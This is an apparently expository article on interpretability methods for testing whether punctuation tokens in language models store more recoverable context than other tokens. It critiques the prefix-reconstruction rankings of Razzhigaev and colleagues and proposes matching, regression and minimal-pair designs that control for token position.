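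Conditional probing does not help with full stops when the baseline is the initial word vector, because every full stop has the same initial vector. The hidden state of the preceding word would be a better baseline. The test would then measure what the full stop makes easier to decode than it was one token earlier, and the researcher could run the same test on "and".

### Adding token type, position and an untrained model

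Conditional probing can control for position as a clue if the researcher trains a baseline probe on only the token type and the four position variables. In the earlier template, where favourable reviews say "heartwarming" and are therefore two tokens longer, this probe would reach a loss of zero, so the hidden state could add nothing. In more natural text, position might reduce the loss from 0.693 to 0.600 nats. If adding the hidden state then reduces it to 0.325, the state has contributed 0.275 nats rather than 0.368.

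If the labels are balanced at every position, this baseline removes nothing. Its loss stays at 0.693 nats, so the full stop still scores 0.368 and every token before "dull" still scores zero. Only a comparison with other tokens that come after the same text can remove that part of the full stop's advantage.

A model with random weights is a useful baseline because causal attention mixes earlier tokens into later ones even without training. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem also holds both before and after training. A researcher can measure how much more usable information full stops carry than words in the trained model, then subtract the same gap measured in several random models. An untrained model has not learned to use full stops as summary points, so a consistent gap there comes from the architecture and the arrangement of the text.

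The gain that remains after the subtraction is due to training, but not necessarily to punctuation. If a model learned to carry the verdict forward to every later token, the word "and" in the same position would have gained as much as the full stop.

### How much text one vector can hold

Full stops might matter more if ordinary hidden states had no room for a sentence. A simple calculation suggests that they have plenty. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, note that a vector of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each can encode at most

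$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 N}$$

tokens from a vocabulary of size $N$. For 2,048 numbers of 16 bits and a vocabulary of 128,256, the limit is about 1,931 tokens.

To see how close a real model could get, they trained a separate vector for each text. They placed it in front of the text and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model, whose weights stayed fixed, predicted the text from it. With one vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens from books with at least 99% accuracy, but only up to 792 tokens of random words. The reduction in the model's uncertainty was similar, at about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words. Capacity is therefore better measured in bits than in tokens, since the model can already predict much of an ordinary book and needs fewer bits per token to reproduce it.

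The 99% figure overstates how well the method works, because the model received the correct earlier tokens at each step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B generate the text by itself from such vectors, and average accuracy dropped from 99.96% to 40%. Errors tended to occur in the first two tokens and throw off everything after them. They then lengthened the text one token at a time until they could no longer reconstruct it perfectly, which still gave an average of 1,438 tokens. When they cut the model down to its first layer and briefly retrained it, the average was 97, so even here the amount of text "in" the vector depends on the decoder.

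A model that can reconstruct a passage perfectly from a vector can't necessarily use the vector as it would use the text. On a multiple-choice test of how passages continue, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.9% with the original passage. Adding a vector that encoded the passage perfectly reduced the score to 40.8%, even though the passage was still there. On a test that required the model to write its answer, the vector reduced accuracy almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. Tarasov and colleagues suggest that these vectors steer the model into producing the text rather than encode the text's content in a flexible form.

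A hidden state from normal text processing comes from a model trained to predict what comes next, and nobody has tuned the state itself to store anything. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tested how much text they could recover from such states. They took random passages from Wikipedia, extracted the last token's hidden state from one layer, and trained a small network to convert it into input for a second language model, which tried to write out the passage. For 16-token passages, word overlap with the original was between 0.45 and 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the models. When they trained on states paired with unrelated passages, performance fell sharply, so the second model was not just guessing plausible text.

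About half of 16 tokens could be decoded from Zhao and colleagues' states, far fewer than the 1,438 from a crammed vector, so vector size probably isn't what limits ordinary states. The crammed vectors were at the model's input, though, while Zhao and colleagues' states came from its middle layers. Zhao and colleagues cut the passages at random, so most presumably ended mid-sentence, and much of the preceding text can evidently be decoded from the states at ordinary words.

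Recovery was also worse for longer passages. With Llama-3.1-8B, word overlap was about 0.60 for 8-token passages and 0.36 for 64-token ones, though the general topic was easier to recover than the wording. A full stop at index 64 could therefore score well below a noun at index 8 even if punctuation did gather information.

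## Reconstructing the preceding text from single tokens

Determiners and punctuation ranked highest when a decoder had to reconstruct all the text before a token from that token's hidden states alone. A later token has more text before it to reconstruct, so its score depends on its position as well as on what its hidden states contain. A late position helps a probe that predicts a single verdict, but it can lower a token's reconstruction score.

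### How the decoder works

To score a token, Razzhigaev and colleagues run the text through the model under study and save the token's hidden states at every layer. A linear pooling layer learns to combine these states into one vector, which a two-layer network converts into an embedding, $e_t$. A second language model takes $e_t$ as input and is trained to generate the prefix. This model starts as a copy of the first, but its weights can change during training.

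They trained this system on random fragments from six datasets: TinyStories, Tiny-Textbooks, Tiny-Lessons, Tiny-Orca-Textbooks, Tiny-Codes and textbooks-are-all-you-need-lite. As the names suggest, these are mostly simple stories, teaching material and code.

The score of the token at index $t$ is

$$C_t = -\log P(y_1, \dots, y_{t-1} \mid e_t)$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ are the tokens of the prefix. A lower score means that the decoder gave the true prefix a higher probability, which Razzhigaev and colleagues take as a sign that the token holds more context.

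The decoder writes from left to right, so the probability of the prefix is a product with one factor for each token:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_{t-1} \mid e_t) = \prod_{j=1}^{t-1} P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, e_t)$$

Suppose the decoder receives the embedding of the full stop in "The film was dull." Given the correct earlier words each time, it assigns a probability of 0.2 to "The", 0.1 to "film", 0.5 to "was" and 0.1 to "dull". The product is 0.001, so the score is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, which averages 1.7 nats per token.

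The decoder can reconstruct some of the text without using the full stop's embedding. After "The film", for example, any competent language model would give "was" a fair probability. The score therefore reflects both the information in the hidden states and what the decoder could have guessed by itself.

The decoder is also as large as the model under study, so it may extract a lot of usable information that a linear probe would miss. Because it draws on all layers at once, its score doesn't show which layer holds the information. Attention at any one layer can use only that layer's vectors, so the model may have less information available there than the decoder does. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder's architecture, training data and optimisation may affect the accuracy of their method.

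### The ranking by part of speech

Razzhigaev and colleagues scored every token in random fragments of Wikipedia articles. They used a record of the original words to group the scores by part of speech. Prefixes were easiest to reconstruct from determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks, and hardest from nouns and adjectives. Determiners and punctuation had the lowest average loss in every model they examined from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

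*When a Comma Holds More Context Than a Noun* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025), which is the same paper under another title, plots the scores for six models: OPT with 1.3, 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3. The plots show five categories, labelled "DT", ".", "NN", "JJ" and "NNS". In the Penn Treebank, a standard scheme for tagging English, these labels stand for determiners, sentence-final punctuation, singular nouns, adjectives and plural nouns. Commas have a separate label, so if the paper followed this scheme, the plots contain no commas, although the title mentions one. The plots also contain no prepositions, so the evidence for prepositions is a statement in the text.

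Neither version of the paper gives the average scores as numbers, so it is hard to say how much better full stops scored than nouns, or whether they scored better than determiners at all.

The score also correlates with a property of the hidden states that can be measured without a text decoder. For each token, Razzhigaev and colleagues measured how well a single linear map could predict its hidden state at one layer from its state at the layer before. Tokens with lower reconstruction loss tended to have smaller prediction errors. The correlation was positive in all 13 models they tested, but ranged from 0.05 in Llama 3 8B to 0.56 in Gemma 2 9B. This is some evidence that the score reflects more than quirks of the decoder. However, position alone could still produce a correlation, because the first tokens of a text have both short prefixes and unusual hidden states.

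(The paper's other experiment, which deleted such tokens from prompts, tests whether models need them rather than how much context they hold.)

### What the paper leaves open

The paper does not break the scores down by position. It does not report how many fragments were used for training or testing, how long they were, or whether they began at the start of a sentence. It also does not explain how the experimenters chose the tokens to train on or how they scored words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens.

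The paper also leaves unclear whether the plotted loss is a sum over the prefix or an average per token. The formula for $C_t$ gives a sum, since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. But the paper calls the score a cross-entropy loss and mentions evaluating the reconstruction by its perplexity, and researchers normally compute both from an average.

Neither the paper nor the documentation of its accompanying software specifies the fragment lengths, the sampling or the choice between sum and average. For version 0.0.7 of their Python package, Razzhigaev and colleagues refer users to an earlier paper from the same group, *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. The README for that paper lists functions for loading Wikipedia text and for measuring linearity and other geometric properties of hidden states, but none for reconstructing a prefix. The online demo from Razzhigaev and colleagues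 has a single small program file and no scripts for training a decoder or sampling text. On the demo's page, they explain only that tokens with more context get lower scores.

The plots' axes run from roughly 2.5 to somewhere between 20 and 25. If the scores are sums in nats, this range suggests that the text fragments were short. Suppose the decoder's loss without the hidden states is about 3 nats per token. A score of 20 would then correspond to only about seven tokens. For a 100-token prefix, a score of 20 would mean that the hidden states had reduced the loss by 280 of 300 nats. That seems implausible, because Zhao and colleagues could decode only about half of a 16-token passage.

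The scores would also be strange if they were averages. Guessing uniformly among Llama 3's 128,256 tokens gives a loss of 11.8 nats per token. A trained decoder should rarely do worse than that over a long prefix, but it easily could when the prefix is a single rare word. Whether or not the scores are averages, some probably come from short prefixes, although a plot's axis can extend well beyond most of the data.

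### How prefix length biases the score

Write $A(n)$ for the loss the decoder would have on a prefix of $n$ tokens without any hidden state, and $G$ for the amount by which the hidden state reduces it. The total loss and the loss per token are then

$$C = A(n) - G, \qquad \frac{C}{n} = \frac{A(n) - G}{n}$$

Suppose that the decoder's loss is 3 nats per token without a hidden state, and that every hidden state reduces the total loss by 20 nats, whatever its token type or position. After a 10-token prefix, the total loss is 30 − 20 = 10 nats, or 1.0 per token. After a 50-token prefix, it is 150 − 20 = 130 nats, or 2.6 per token. The later token looks much worse on both measures, even though both hidden states reduce the loss by the same amount.

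A probe for a fact stated once has the opposite bias, because a later token is more likely to come after the fact.

The assumption of 3 nats per token is too simple, though, because a language model gets better at predicting a text as it sees more of it. The decoder has no earlier words to use at the start of the prefix, but by the fiftieth token it can use the topic, the names and the style. Suppose instead that, without a hidden state, the decoder's loss is 5 nats on each of the first ten tokens and 2 nats on each later one.

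| Cost without the hidden state | Prefix length | Total loss | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nats for every token | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 3 nats for every token | 50 | 130 | 2.6 |
| 5 nats for the first ten tokens, then 2 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 5 nats for the first ten tokens, then 2 | 50 | 110 | 2.2 |

The later token still has the higher total loss, but its loss per token is now lower. With $G$ fixed, the total cannot fall as the prefix gets longer, because no token has a negative loss. The loss per token rises if the next token's loss is above the current average and falls if it is below. In the last two rows, the average after ten tokens is 3.0 and the next token's loss is 2, so the average falls.

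The size of the bias depends on the length of the fragments and on whether the loss is a total or a per-token average. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token document made up of twenty-token sentences, full stops have an average index of 510 and other tokens average 500. At 3 nats per token, this ten-token difference adds 30 nats to the total loss, more than the 20 nats the hidden state supplies. It adds less than 0.001 nats to the loss per token, because 20 nats barely change an average over 500 tokens. If each fragment is a single twenty-token sentence, the full stop has a 19-token prefix and the other tokens have nine on average. The total loss still differs by 30 nats, but the loss per token is now 1.95 nats for the full stop and 0.78 for a word with a nine-token prefix.

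The effect on the published ranking depends on whether the scores are totals or averages. If they are totals, longer prefixes put full stops at a disadvantage wherever they come later than other tokens. Full stops still ranked near the top, so in that case length cannot explain their rank, and the ranking may understate how much context they hold. If the scores are averages, full stops could have benefited because the decoder predicts better as it sees more of the text. The size of this benefit would depend on the unreported fragment lengths.

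Prefix length could have given determiners an advantage. When a fragment opens with "The", that token has an empty prefix, so its total loss is zero, the best possible score, even if its hidden states hold nothing about earlier text. This would matter if the fragments were short and began at the start of a sentence. If the experimenters cut them at random points in the articles, determiners would have little or no advantage from prefix length.

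### A score that does not depend on prefix length

Since $C = A(n) - G$, a researcher can recover $G$ by measuring $A(n)$ and subtracting $C$. This gives 20 nats for all four rows of the table. To measure $A(n)$, the researcher trains a second decoder that receives a fixed vector in place of the embedding and scores it on the same prefix. Feeding zeros to the original decoder would be quicker but less reliable. That decoder was never trained without a hidden state, so it might do worse than a decoder trained that way and make $G$ look too large.

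The second decoder should also receive the token's identity. A full stop, for example, shows by itself that the preceding words end a sentence, so that information should not be attributed to the hidden state.

Subtraction also corrects for text that is easy to predict. Suppose the words before a full stop have a loss of 20 nats without the full stop's hidden state and 12 with it, while an equally long prefix before a noun has a loss of 30 nats without the noun's hidden state and 18 with it. The loss with the hidden state is lower for the full stop, but the noun's state reduces the loss by 12 nats and the full stop's by only 8.

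Some bias remains, and it now favours later tokens. At 3 nats per token, a five-token prefix contains only 15 nats, so no hidden state there can supply 20. Expressing $G$ as a share of $A(n)$ would bring back the penalty for later tokens. In the first example, 20 nats is 67% of the loss on a 10-token prefix but 13% of the loss on a 50-token one.

A better solution is to have the decoder reconstruct a fixed number of tokens, $k$, immediately before the token it is scoring. Every token then has the same amount of text to recover, and the researcher leaves out tokens with fewer than $k$ predecessors. If $p$ is the decoder with the hidden state and $p_0$ the one without it, the gain on the token at lag $\ell$ is

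$$g_\ell(t) = \ln \frac{p(y_{t-\ell} \mid y_{t-k}, \dots, y_{t-\ell-1}, h_t)}{p_0(y_{t-\ell} \mid y_{t-k}, \dots, y_{t-\ell-1}, y_t)}$$

and the repaired score is the sum of these gains:

$$G_k(t) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} g_\ell(t)$$

Higher values are better here, unlike with $C_t$. Using the hidden state $h_t$ from one layer instead of pooling all layers would also show where in the model the information is.

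The choice of $k$ affects what the score can detect. With $k = 10$, the score for the full stop of a twenty-token sentence doesn't count information about the first half of the sentence, except where that information helps to predict the second half. With $k = 100$, the decoder has to recover several sentences, and the researcher cannot use the first hundred tokens of each text. Reporting scores for a few values of $k$ would show whether a ranking depends on $k$.

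The gains at each lag are also worth reporting, along with their sum. Two hidden states might each supply 20 nats, but one supplies 18 of them on the last three tokens while the other supplies 1 nat on each of the last twenty. The first holds little more than the latest words, and the second is closer to what people mean by a summary.

How those figures split across lags depends on the order in which the decoder writes. A left-to-right decoder reaches the most recent words last, when it can already predict some of them from the earlier ones, so less of its success on them is attributed to the hidden state. A right-to-left decoder would attribute more to the hidden state at short lags. For ideal decoders the total is the same in either direction, because the word probabilities multiply to the probability of the same text. A researcher could train one decoder for each direction and check how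 much the split changes.

Even a good score on all these measures would be weak evidence about some kinds of summary. If half of all reviews are favourable, knowing a review's verdict can reduce uncertainty about its wording by at most 0.69 nats, however long the review is. A full stop that held only the verdict would gain no more than that, while a noun that held the exact wording of the previous phrase might gain 10 nats. Reconstruction measures how much of the wording one can recover. Tigges and colleagues' claim about commas and full stops concerns only sentiment, so a probe for sentiment is a more sensitive test of it.

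Like any probe, the decoder needs equal numbers of training examples for each token type, but balancing by part of speech is not enough. English has a handful of determiners and many thousands of nouns, so most individual nouns would still be rare in the training data. It would be fairer to compare the full stop with individual words, such as "the", "in" and "people", using the same number of training examples for each.

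The training examples should also be balanced by position. If most of them have short prefixes, the decoder will get little training on long ones and will therefore score worse on late tokens. Fixing $k$ removes most of this problem but not all of it, because hidden states themselves change with index. The researcher can divide positions into bands, such as indices 101–200 and 201–300, and draw the same number of training examples of each token type from every band.

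### What determiners and prepositions imply

The usual argument for summary points is that full stops and commas close a stretch of text. This does not apply to "the", which opens a noun phrase, or to "in", which normally comes before the words it governs. If these tokens hold as much recoverable context as punctuation, a token can score highly without closing a stretch of text. The ranking could be due to something that punctuation, articles and prepositions share, such as being common or having little meaning of their own.

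The ranking therefore supports the paper's broad claim, that seemingly minor tokens hold a surprising amount of context, better than it supports a claim about punctuation. Punctuation looks special when full stops are compared with nouns partly because nouns score so low. Suppose the repaired scores were 20 nats for full stops, 20 for determiners and 12 for nouns. Full stops would score 8 nats higher than nouns, and they would also beat the average of all other tokens because nouns would pull that average down, but they would score no higher than determiners.

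Punctuation might still have an effect beyond what it shares with function words. Testing for it would require comparing full stops with determiners and prepositions in the same positions, and the published results don't include that comparison.

Punctuation may also explain why determiners score well. In "The film was dull. The acting was worse.", the second "The" comes right after a full stop. If the full stop has gathered information about the first sentence, attention can copy it to "The" at the next layer, and the decoder will recover it there too. Scoring determiners that open a sentence separately from those in the middle would test this. If only the first group did well, the high rank of determiners would be compatible with summary points at full stops. Prepositions are harder to explain this way, since most come in the middle of a clause with no punctuation just before them.

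## Comparing punctuation with other tokens at the same position

To test whether punctuation gathers information, researchers have to compare it with other tokens that occupy the same position and follow the same text. Such pairs are rare in natural text, so researchers can either approximate the comparison, by matching tokens or adjusting for position in a regression, or write the pairs themselves.

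### The quantity to estimate

Usable information is an average over many hidden states. A single state contributes the gain in log-probability that the decoder gets from it:

$$g_i = \ln f(V_i \mid h_i) - \ln f_0(V_i)$$

$f$ is the best decoder that receives the state, and $f_0$ is the best one that does not. Suppose $f_0$ gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.5. If $f$ gives it 0.9 at a full stop, the gain is $\ln 1.8$, or 0.588 nats. If $f$ gives it 0.8 at "and" at the same position, the gain is 0.470 nats, which is 0.118 nats less than at the full stop.

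Write $x$ for the position variables, $c$ for the preceding text and $G(k, x, c)$ for the average gain at a token of type $k$. The quantity to estimate is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\left[\,G(\text{full stop}, x, c) - G(\text{other}, x, c)\,\right]$$

If $\tau$ is positive, full stops hold more decodable information about earlier text than the other tokens would in their place.

The formula does not define "other." Razzhigaev and colleagues ranked determiners above nouns, so a researcher should name the comparison tokens in advance and report a separate result for each.

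A single decoder shared by all token types will do worse on any type that stores the verdict in a less common format, even if the information is there. Training a separate decoder for each type, on the same number of examples with the same distribution of positions, avoids this.

### Matching and stratifying natural text

The simplest method is to sort tokens into bins by position, compare full stops with other tokens inside each bin, and average the differences. Statisticians call this *stratification*.

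An invented example shows how much controlling for position can change the result. A researcher measures how much usable information each token in a set of short passages holds about the passage's topic. Each passage is on one of four equally common topics, so the maximum is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. The researcher splits every passage into an early and a late half.

| Token type | Early half (nats) | Late half (nats) | Share in early half | Overall average (nats) |
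|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stops | 0.50 | 0.88 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Other tokens | 0.48 | 0.86 | 68% | 0.60 |

Full stops score 0.20 nats higher than other tokens overall, but only 0.02 nats higher within each half of the sequence. The rest of the gap comes from position, because late tokens of either type score 0.38 nats higher than early ones, and 80% of the full stops are in the late half, compared with 32% of the other tokens. Multiplying that difference of 48 percentage points by 0.38 gives 0.18 nats.

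Even the remaining 0.02 might be due to position. Two bins are coarse, and full stops probably come later than other tokens even within each half. If they come two tokens later on average, and scores rise by 0.01 nats per token, position accounts for the whole gap. Narrower bins would reduce the problem but leave fewer tokens in each. *Matching* uses the narrowest possible bins, pairing every full stop with a word that has the same index, distance from sentence start and lag.

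When the gap varies between bins, the average gap depends on how the researcher weights them. Suppose the gap is zero in the early half of the sequence and 0.10 nats in the late half, which contains 80% of the full stops and 30% of the other tokens. The average is then 0.08 nats when weighted by the positions of full stops and 0.03 nats when weighted by the positions of other tokens. Weighting by full stops is the natural choice because the claim about summary points concerns full stops where writers put them.

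To check whether a small gap could be due to chance, the researcher can shuffle the labels "full stop" and "other" among the tokens in each bin and recompute the gap many times. This preserves any relationship between position and score. The number of shuffles limits the strength of the evidence. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 20 shuffles within bins in a study of how a small model's vectors come to reflect word meaning. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the result passes the usual 5% threshold only if the real gap is larger than every shuffled gap.

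### When no word shares the full stop's position

Within one sentence, the final full stop has a higher index than every word, so no word in that sentence matches its position, however narrow the bins. This is a case of *lack of overlap*, where some members of one group have values that no member of the other group has.

Some full stops can be matched with words at the same distance from the start of a longer sentence. If a text has equal numbers of 5-, 10- and 20-token sentences, a full stop at distance 4 has matches in the 10-token and 20-token sentences, and one at distance 9 has matches in the 20-token sentences. A full stop at distance 19 has none, so a third of the full stops drop out of the comparison. The result then describes only the shorter sentences, where a summary would be least useful.

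The alternative is to accept imperfect matches. *Learning to Read Out* drew its control tokens from the same bins of frequency, length and several other features as the tokens under study, and relaxed the match whenever a bin was empty. This is reasonable when the mismatched feature has little effect on the outcome. With full stops, however, the empty bins are at the end of long sentences, so relaxing the match compares late full stops with earlier words and brings back the position confound where it is largest.

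Even an exact match on distance equates only the amount of preceding text. The full stop in "The film was dull." is at distance 4, and so is "recommended" in "The film that Anna recommended turned out to be dull." By that point, the verdict has appeared only in the short sentence. Suppose that the verdict appears before the full stop in 90% of five-token sentences, but by the same distance in only 40% of longer sentences. If every token holds 0.5 nats about a verdict that has appeared and nothing about one that has not, full stops average 0.45 nats and the matched words average 0.20. The gap of 0.25 nats is due to when the verdict appears, not to punctuation. Matching on lag as well would remove it, since lag records whether the verdict has appeared and how long ago.

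In natural text, no word is as far through its sentence as the final full stop, which is always 100% of the way through. Commas are easier to match because they occur in the middle of sentences, where many words are equally far through their sentences. A researcher limited to natural text would therefore learn more from commas.

### Adjusting for position with a regression

A regression uses all the tokens, including those without an exact match, and estimates how the gain depends on position. With $P_i = 1$ for a full stop and 0 for any other token, a suitable model is

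$$g_i = a + \tau P_i + s_1(t_i) + s_2(d_i) + s_3(\ell_i) + P_i\,u(d_i) + e_i$$

The functions $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are smooth curves for index, distance from sentence start and lag. The regression can separate their effects only if these three variables vary independently in the text. The function $u$ is an *interaction* that lets the effect of being a full stop change with distance. If the researcher shifts $u$ so that it averages zero over the full stops, $\tau$ is the average effect at their positions. The regression can omit distance to the readout position, because later text does not affect earlier hidden states in a causal language model.

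The curves have to be flexible because information rarely accumulates linearly. In another invented example, words at distances 0 to 4 hold 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 nats about the verdict, and full stops at distance 6 also hold 0.5. The best-fitting straight line for the words predicts 0.78 nats at distance 6, more than the 0.693 nats that a two-way verdict contains. Full stops would appear to hold 0.28 nats less than expected for their position, only because the line misses that the information has levelled off.

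A flexible curve would follow the levelling off, but this example has no words at distance 6, so the regression would still have to extrapolate from shorter distances. Stratification would show this gap as an empty bin. A regression table gives an estimate and a standard error whether or not comparable words exist, so researchers should plot the positions of both token types before trusting the estimate.

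The errors $e_i$ also need attention, because tokens from the same document are not independent. They share a topic, an author and often the very label that the decoder has to predict. If each document supplies $m$ tokens whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor of roughly

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

For 100 documents with 50 tokens each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9. The 5,000 tokens are equivalent to about 850 independent ones, and ordinary standard errors for the average are too small by a factor of 2.4. *Clustering* the errors by document corrects for this. The same dependence affects the decoder. If tokens from one review appear in both the training and test sets, the decoder may identify the review instead of decoding the verdict, so each document should be entirely in one set.

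In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) report both raw gaps and adjusted effects. They compared Olmo 3 7B, a standard transformer, with Olmo Hybrid 7B, which also has recurrent layers that update a running state from one token to the next. For each token in the test texts, they subtracted the hybrid's prediction loss from the transformer's. The hybrid's average advantage was 0.0384 nats on content words, such as nouns and verbs, which was 61% larger than its advantage of 0.0238 nats on function words. They then fitted a regression to test whether this pattern held among otherwise similar tokens. After the adjustment, the hybrid's advantage was still above the overall average on content words and below it on function words. The advantage also tended to be larger on parts of speech with larger vocabularies, but this relationship weakened after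 the adjustment.

Their regression controls for the source of the text, whether the token is a whole word or a piece of one, and its relative position in the 8,192-token input sequence. It also controls for the average loss of the two models and the square of that average, whether the token repeats earlier text, how long ago it last occurred, and how common it is. These controls are sensible for their question, but someone testing punctuation would need to change them, because the regression omits distance from the start of the sentence, treats the effect of position as linear, and does not let the effect of a part of speech vary with position. Li and Merrill do not report clustering by document. Their "punctuation" category combines commas, full stops, colons, quotation marks and dashes.

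Their outcome also differs. A model predicts a full stop from the hidden state of the token before it, so an effect for punctuation in this regression reflects how well each model predicts punctuation, not what it stores at the punctuation token.

Carrying over the control for the next word's loss could bias the comparison. If full stops gather information that helps the model predict the next word, this control would compare them with words after which the model predicts equally well, removing part of the effect being measured. Position variables are safe to control for because their values are fixed before the model processes the token.

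### Minimal pairs

A more direct approach is to construct a *minimal pair*. The researcher takes a prefix such as "The film was dull", adds a full stop to one copy and "and" or "because" to the other, and probes the hidden state at the last token of each. This matches the position variables and also holds the preceding text fixed, which neither matching nor regression can do.

Comparing pairs also takes far less data. Some prefixes are easier to decode than others whatever token follows, and subtracting within a pair cancels that difference. If gains have a standard deviation of 0.30 nats and the two members of a pair have a correlation of 0.9, the paired design needs a tenth as many examples as one with unrelated prefixes. Both members of a pair have to be in the training data or both in the test data, or the decoder may be tested on a prefix it was trained on.

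The researcher should choose which token follows each prefix instead of using the one in the original text. In real reviews, people may write "but" more often after a negative remark than after a positive one, so "but" would itself carry some information about the verdict. Adding each token to every prefix removes this clue but produces some odd text. Using only prefixes after which the model assigns both tokens a reasonable probability, say at least 5%, limits the oddity. The result then applies to places where the sentence might plausibly end or continue.

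The result can depend on which token replaces the full stop. "Because" introduces a reason, so the next few words depend heavily on the verdict, and information about the verdict helps the model predict them more than it would after a full stop. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) notes that training optimises the last layer's hidden state to predict the next token, and that this state need not represent the meaning of the whole prefix. A difference in that layer might therefore reflect what usually follows each token. Researchers should also probe earlier layers and report results for several replacements, since better probe results at a full stop than at "and", but not than at "because", are only weak evidence that punctuation is special.

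A token with no meaning could also replace the punctuation mark. *StateSwap* (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary, left its vector untrained, and read the hidden state at that token. It gave the model two prompts for each multiple-choice question, with different instructions of equal length so that the new token always had the same index. An untrained token after "The film was dull" would show what a hidden state can collect when the model has learned nothing about that token's role. But a low score might only mean that the hidden state is abnormal, because the model never processed such a token in training.

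Tokenisation can spoil a pair without the researcher noticing. Li and Merrill point out that a closing bracket and the colon after it can form a single token. Some tokenisers also merge a full stop with a following quotation mark or line break. The problem is worse if the text stops right after the mark because, according to *Are you going to finish that?* (2026), the end of a prompt forces a token boundary that biases the model's predictions. It is safer to tokenise each text with a natural continuation, check that the tokens before the critical one are identical, and then read the state at that token.

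Some existing material is close to minimal pairs. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* trained decoders to reconstruct a sentence or list from the hidden state at its final full stop in seven language models. The decoders reproduced simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet." perfectly at every layer tested. They typically reproduced more than 85% of lists and more than 50% of complex sentences word for word. This is strong evidence that the full stop's hidden state contains the text, but the experimenters tested no other token at those positions. For the simple sentences, a comparison would have been uninformative anyway, because a score of 100% leaves no room for a full stop to score higher than "poet".

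The lists are more promising. They contain three to five nouns, separated by commas and ending in a full stop. After "Here is a list of words: lion, trouble, kindness", the next token is a full stop in a three-word list and a comma in a longer one. Decoding the same three nouns from both tokens would compare two punctuation marks with the same prefix, only one of which ends the sentence. Adding "and" as a third possible next token would allow a comparison between punctuation and a word at the same position.

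A further experiment in the same paper suggests that ordinary tokens also carry information from earlier text. The researchers replaced the hidden states of GPT-OSS, one of the seven models, with approximations calculated from a formula. Across six tasks, the model did best when the formula for each token included all the preceding tokens as well as the token itself. The experiment did not measure whether full stops carry more of this information than other tokens.

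### Separating the mark from the boundary

A full stop differs from "and" because it is a punctuation mark and because it shows that the sentence has ended. Models seem to represent both. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists learned features of a language model and describes the text that activates each one. One feature responds to sentence-ending full stops. Another responds to full stops and to short tokens such as "of" and "Not" where sentences end or clauses change. A probe that does well at full stops might benefit from either kind of feature.

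Crossing the two properties gives four cases. Each column of the table has its own prefix, and the token to probe is in bold. The text is in lower case, as in many chat messages, because missing punctuation is more natural in that style.

| | Sentence boundary | No boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | the dull film bored us **.** | the dull film bored dr **.** |
| No punctuation | the dull film bored us **anna** (left early) | the dull film bored dr **lee** |

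If each word is one token, all four critical tokens are at index 6, with a lag of 4 from "dull". The prefix is identical within each column, so each column is a minimal pair. The prefixes differ by one word between columns.

Write $m$ for the score of "lee", $\pi$ for the effect of punctuation, $\beta$ for the effect of a boundary, and $\gamma$ for any extra effect when the two occur together. The scores are then

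$$\text{lee} = m, \quad \text{dr.} = m + \pi, \quad \text{anna} = m + \beta, \quad \text{us.} = m + \pi + \beta + \gamma$$

Suppose the values are 0.40 nats for words in mid-sentence, 0.42 for punctuation marks in mid-sentence, 0.50 for words at a sentence boundary and 0.60 for sentence-final full stops. The full stops then exceed the mid-sentence words by 0.20 nats. The mark alone contributes 0.02 of this difference and the boundary alone 0.10, while the other 0.08 arises only when a mark closes a sentence. A researcher who compared only the full stops and the mid-sentence words might attribute all 0.20 to punctuation.

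These effects correspond to different theories. If the model gathers information at every full stop because of the token's identity, $\pi$ should be large, and the effect should also appear at the full stop in "dr." If the model gathers information whenever a sentence ends, $\beta$ should be large. If full stops are summary points because they close sentences, $\gamma$ should be large, but a study of only sentence-final full stops cannot distinguish this theory from the other two.

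Full stops in abbreviations are useful because they occur in mid-sentence and so share their positions with ordinary words. British writers usually put "Dr Lee" and American writers "Dr. Lee", so both versions of the right-hand column are natural. "Etc." and "p.m." are less suitable because they often end sentences, so the model may treat their full stops as possible boundaries. With "e.g.", the tokenizer may merge the letters and marks into tokens that never occur at the end of a sentence. The comparison is also narrow, because "Lee" is a name and the model may treat names differently from other words.

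A boundary without punctuation is the hardest case to construct. The word "anna" begins a new sentence, but at that point the model has processed only "the dull film bored us anna", which might be a slip or an unusual construction. If the probe scores poorly there, the model may not have detected the boundary yet. Reading the state a few tokens later would give the model more evidence but also increase the lag. "Anna" and the full stop also cannot match on all the position variables at once, because their distances from sentence start are 0 and 5.

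Removing full stops from edited prose makes the problem worse, because the result looks like a mistake and the model has seen little text like it. Transcripts and chat logs are better sources, as long as all four cases come from them. Line breaks in poems or headings are not a good alternative, because a line break is itself a token that marks a boundary and so belongs with the punctuation.

### Published tests

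No published study appears to have compared the information in hidden states at punctuation with that at other tokens in the same positions. The closest is *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026), which changed the text and measured how well models predicted a later word.

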